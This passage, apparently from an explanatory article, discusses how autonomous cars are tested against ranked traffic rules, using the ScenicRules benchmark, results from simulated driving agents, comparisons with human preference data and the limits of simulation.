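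Like the mission rewards of 4, 2 and 1, these weights preserve the ranking, because breaking the rule about vehicles is penalised more than breaking both lower rules.

The error value does not measure how severe a violation is. If the car brakes for a vehicle 24.9 m away, it hits it at walking pace, but if the vehicle is 20 m away, the impact has 50 times the energy. Both runs have an error value of 4, so a search that only maximises this number does not favour the harder crash. A tester could use the error value to compare runs that break different rules, and the violation scores to compare runs that break the same ones.

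Calculating the error value also means comparing rules that the rulebook leaves unranked. If one rule has three others below it and another has none, the first gets a weight of 8 and the second a weight of 1, even if nobody has decided which matters more.

A robot can get a positive error value even when it chose well. The car on the verge scores 2, so a search would report it as a counterexample, although it took the best of the three options. To judge the choice, a tester has to compare the run with the best possible one, as in Xiao and colleagues' test. Subtracting the lowest achievable error value from the run's own value gives 0 for the car on the verge and 2 for the car that braked in its lane. Finding that lowest value requires a planner at least as good as the one under test.

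A check that takes less work is to compare the robot's behaviour in related situations. In metamorphic testing, which Chur and colleagues describe as a way to test route planners without a precise oracle, testers state how the result should change when the situation changes. For example, adding an obstacle should never make the shortest route shorter. The same idea could test a priority order. If a car stays on the road when the verge is empty, it should also stay on the road when a pedestrian is on the verge. If it doesn't, testers can tell that it has a fault without knowing the best manoeuvre.

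### The ScenicRules benchmark

ScenicRules, the benchmark that supplied the four-rule order, combines a ranked specification with a set of simulated traffic situations. Chang and colleagues collected 19 objectives from earlier research and wrote a formula for each:

| Subject | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Avoid hitting people outside vehicles; avoid hitting vehicles |
| Position on the road | Stay in the drivable area; stay on the correct side; keep to the lane; stay near its centre |
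| Time to collision | Keep enough time before reaching people outside vehicles; the same for vehicles |
| Clearance | Keep a distance from people on the road, people beside it, and vehicles ahead, to the left and to the right |
| Speed | Obey the limit; slow down when approaching a person |
| Trip | Reach the destination; limit jerk, forward or backward acceleration, and sideways acceleration |

Formulas can contain mistakes too. In the paper, the score for time to collision with vehicles repeats a deceleration formula from the rule on approaching people. This is probably a misprint, and the benchmark's software may contain the right formula. An oracle with such an error would measure the wrong quantity in every run.

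There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to rank the 19 objectives, counting rankings that leave some pairs unordered. Chang and colleagues therefore sort the objectives into seven groups and rank the groups, in what they call a hierarchical rulebook. Their default puts safety-critical rules first, followed by road layout, rules that make driving safer without preventing an immediate danger, predictability to other road users, precautions against future risks, progress, and comfort. A user can change the order for a particular vehicle or place. They might rank progress above road layout for an ambulance on duty, so that it can drive against the traffic, or move precautions up for a car with weak brakes.

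For ordinary traffic, one of the two kinds of situation tested, a generator writes short programs in Scenic, a language for describing test scenes. Each program specifies what the tested car does and where the other road users are, but gives details such as speed only as ranges. With up to three other road users, there are more than a million combinations, so the team looked for a small representative set.

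They described each situation as a list of attributes and measured the distance between two situations by counting the attributes that differ. If two situations differ only in whether a car ahead goes straight or turns left, the distance is 1. The software repeatedly added the situation farthest from all those it had already chosen. It picked 100 situations with two other vehicles, and another 100 with two vehicles and a pedestrian. In the second set, each of the 3,132 unchosen situations differed from a chosen one in at most two of seven attributes.

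However, changing two attributes could turn a routine drive into a near miss, for example by moving a car from behind the tested car to the oncoming lane and having it turn left instead of going straight. The set covers the kinds of manoeuvre well, but it may cover the dangers less well.

The other 27 situations are near-accidents from collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes. The team summarised each report in a paragraph, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the summary into a Scenic program in about 30 seconds. Most programs needed only small corrections by hand.

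### How two driving agents failed

Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The rule-based planner receives a path in advance and continually corrects its steering and speed to follow it. The trained policy learned to drive by trial and error in the simulator. The search tried 30 versions of each situation with each agent. The error values below range from 0, for a run that breaks no rules, to 1, for a run that breaks them all.

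| Situations | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value | Different combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Trained | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
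| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Trained | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

The trained policy did slightly worse than the rule-based planner in ordinary traffic but much better in near-accidents. An agent that follows a fixed path may be less able to go round a sudden obstacle, which would explain the difference in near-accidents, but the experiment didn't test this. Across the runs, the trained policy broke every applicable rule at least once, and the rule-based planner broke all but one.

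The same situation could produce quite different failures. In the intersection example from the discussion of leaving the road, the run that ended in a collision has an error value of 4 under the four-rule order, and the run in which the car swerved has a value of 3. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded both runs as failures without distinguishing between them.

The search is designed to find failures, and a run counts as a failure if it breaks any rule, including one about comfort. The high percentages therefore don't mean that these agents would fail on nearly every trip. In some near-accidents, the agent may also have had no way to satisfy every rule, and the benchmark doesn't separate those runs from avoidable failures.

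Averages of the error value are also hard to interpret. If every rule had its own rank, breaking the top rule alone would score just over 0.5. An average of 0.470 could come from frequent collisions, or from rare collisions if the remaining runs break nearly all the lower rules. A regulator would want the collision rate and the severity of each crash.

Finding no failure in 30 attempts would also be weak evidence of safety. If 5 per cent of the possible versions of a situation lead to a collision, 30 random attempts will produce no collision about 21 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent do, the figure is 74 per cent. A search guided by earlier runs should do better than random attempts, but it can still miss a small region of failures if nearby results look harmless.

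### Comparing the rules with people's choices

A car can follow a priority order perfectly and still drive in a way that people dislike. To check the order itself, Chang and colleagues used Reasonable Crowd, a dataset that Helou, Dusi and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 92 traffic situations, each with several trajectories a car could take. Annotators chose the trajectory they preferred from pairs in the same situation. For one pair, eight chose the first and two chose the second.

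A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model combines these choices. It gives each trajectory a strength $s$, so that the probability of a person preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$\frac{s_a}{s_a + s_b}.$$

If the pair above were the only data, the first trajectory would be four times as strong as the second. With many pairs, the model finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, and the stronger trajectory in each pair counts as the group's preference. The typical annotator agreed with the group about 84 per cent of the time.

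The default hierarchical rulebook agreed with the group in 80.9 per cent of comparisons. Adjusting its thresholds, such as the required clearance, raised agreement to 81.8 per cent. An earlier rulebook, combined with a decision tree, had reached 78.4 per cent. A random forest, a learning method that combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret, reached 82.3 per cent after training on the choices.

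Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to differences between people. That is plausible, but a model could still score higher than the annotators' 84 per cent. It would score 100 per cent if it always predicted the group's preference, however much individuals disagreed.

Giving each situation its own priority order raised agreement to about 86 per cent. The team kept the safety-critical group on top and reordered the other four groups, which gives 24 possible orders. The best of these will always match the choices used to select it at least as well as the default order does, and the paper doesn't report a separate test on new choices. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the quirks of these annotators. The result still fits the common-sense view that priorities depend on the situation.

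Agreement at this level shows that the default order usually matches what people prefer. It is weaker evidence that the car's behaviour is acceptable, because people chose the better of two trajectories and both may have been bad. For example, someone can prefer a crash at 20 km/h to one at 50 km/h without finding either acceptable.

The percentage also gives every comparison equal weight. If only 10 of 1,000 comparisons involved a collision, a rulebook could disagree with people on all 10 and still reach 99 per cent agreement. A safety engineer should look separately at agreement on comparisons where somebody could get hurt.

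A rulebook can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Chang and colleagues tried classifying vehicles as ahead, to the left or to the right based on the direction the car faces instead of its future path. This changed the preferred trajectory in only 23 comparisons, but a different rule decided the comparison in 251. Those rules could give different answers in a new situation.

The comparison left out progress and comfort because of limits in the dataset. It therefore can't show how long people think a car should wait for a gap in a crowd, the conflict that cars face most often in busy streets. The annotators were also at no risk, so the people a car passes might judge its clearance differently.

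### What simulation leaves out

A simulated test needs a model of everything that affects the outcome. Chur and colleagues list friction, wear, sensor errors and the behaviour of people among the things that are hard to model. An error in modelling any of them can change which option looks best. For example, the car on the country road may brake at only 4 m/s² on grass. If a simulator gives grass the same grip as asphalt, the simulated car stops in half the distance, and the test could approve a swerve that would hit a pedestrian farther along the verge.

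Other road users may also follow simple scripts. In the sample programs that Chang and colleagues publish, the other cars follow their lanes at a set speed and don't brake for the tested car. Real drivers often brake, so such a test can produce collisions that would not happen on the road. It can also miss real collisions, such as when a swerve startles an oncoming driver into swerving too.

Chur and colleagues report that the same simulated test can give different results on different machines, so a failure may disappear when a developer tries to reproduce it.

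A simulator makes the oracle's task easier because it provides every object's exact position. Nguyen and colleagues used these positions to check whether each object was in the bin, and they note that a real robot would need something like a camera and recognition software. The camera and software can also make errors. If a sensor measures distance to within 0.1 m and a rule requires 2 m of clearance, a reading of 1.95 m doesn't show whether the robot broke the rule. The tester can record the run as undecided, or require a reading of at least 2.1 m and accept that some good runs will fail.

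Real-world tests avoid many of these problems, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can stage a dangerous conflict with real pedestrians. Chur and colleagues describe a common practice of using simulation during development and physical tests for validation. For the car beside the verge, engineers could measure its braking on dry and wet grass at a closed track, put those values into the simulator, and check whether leaving the road is still the best option.
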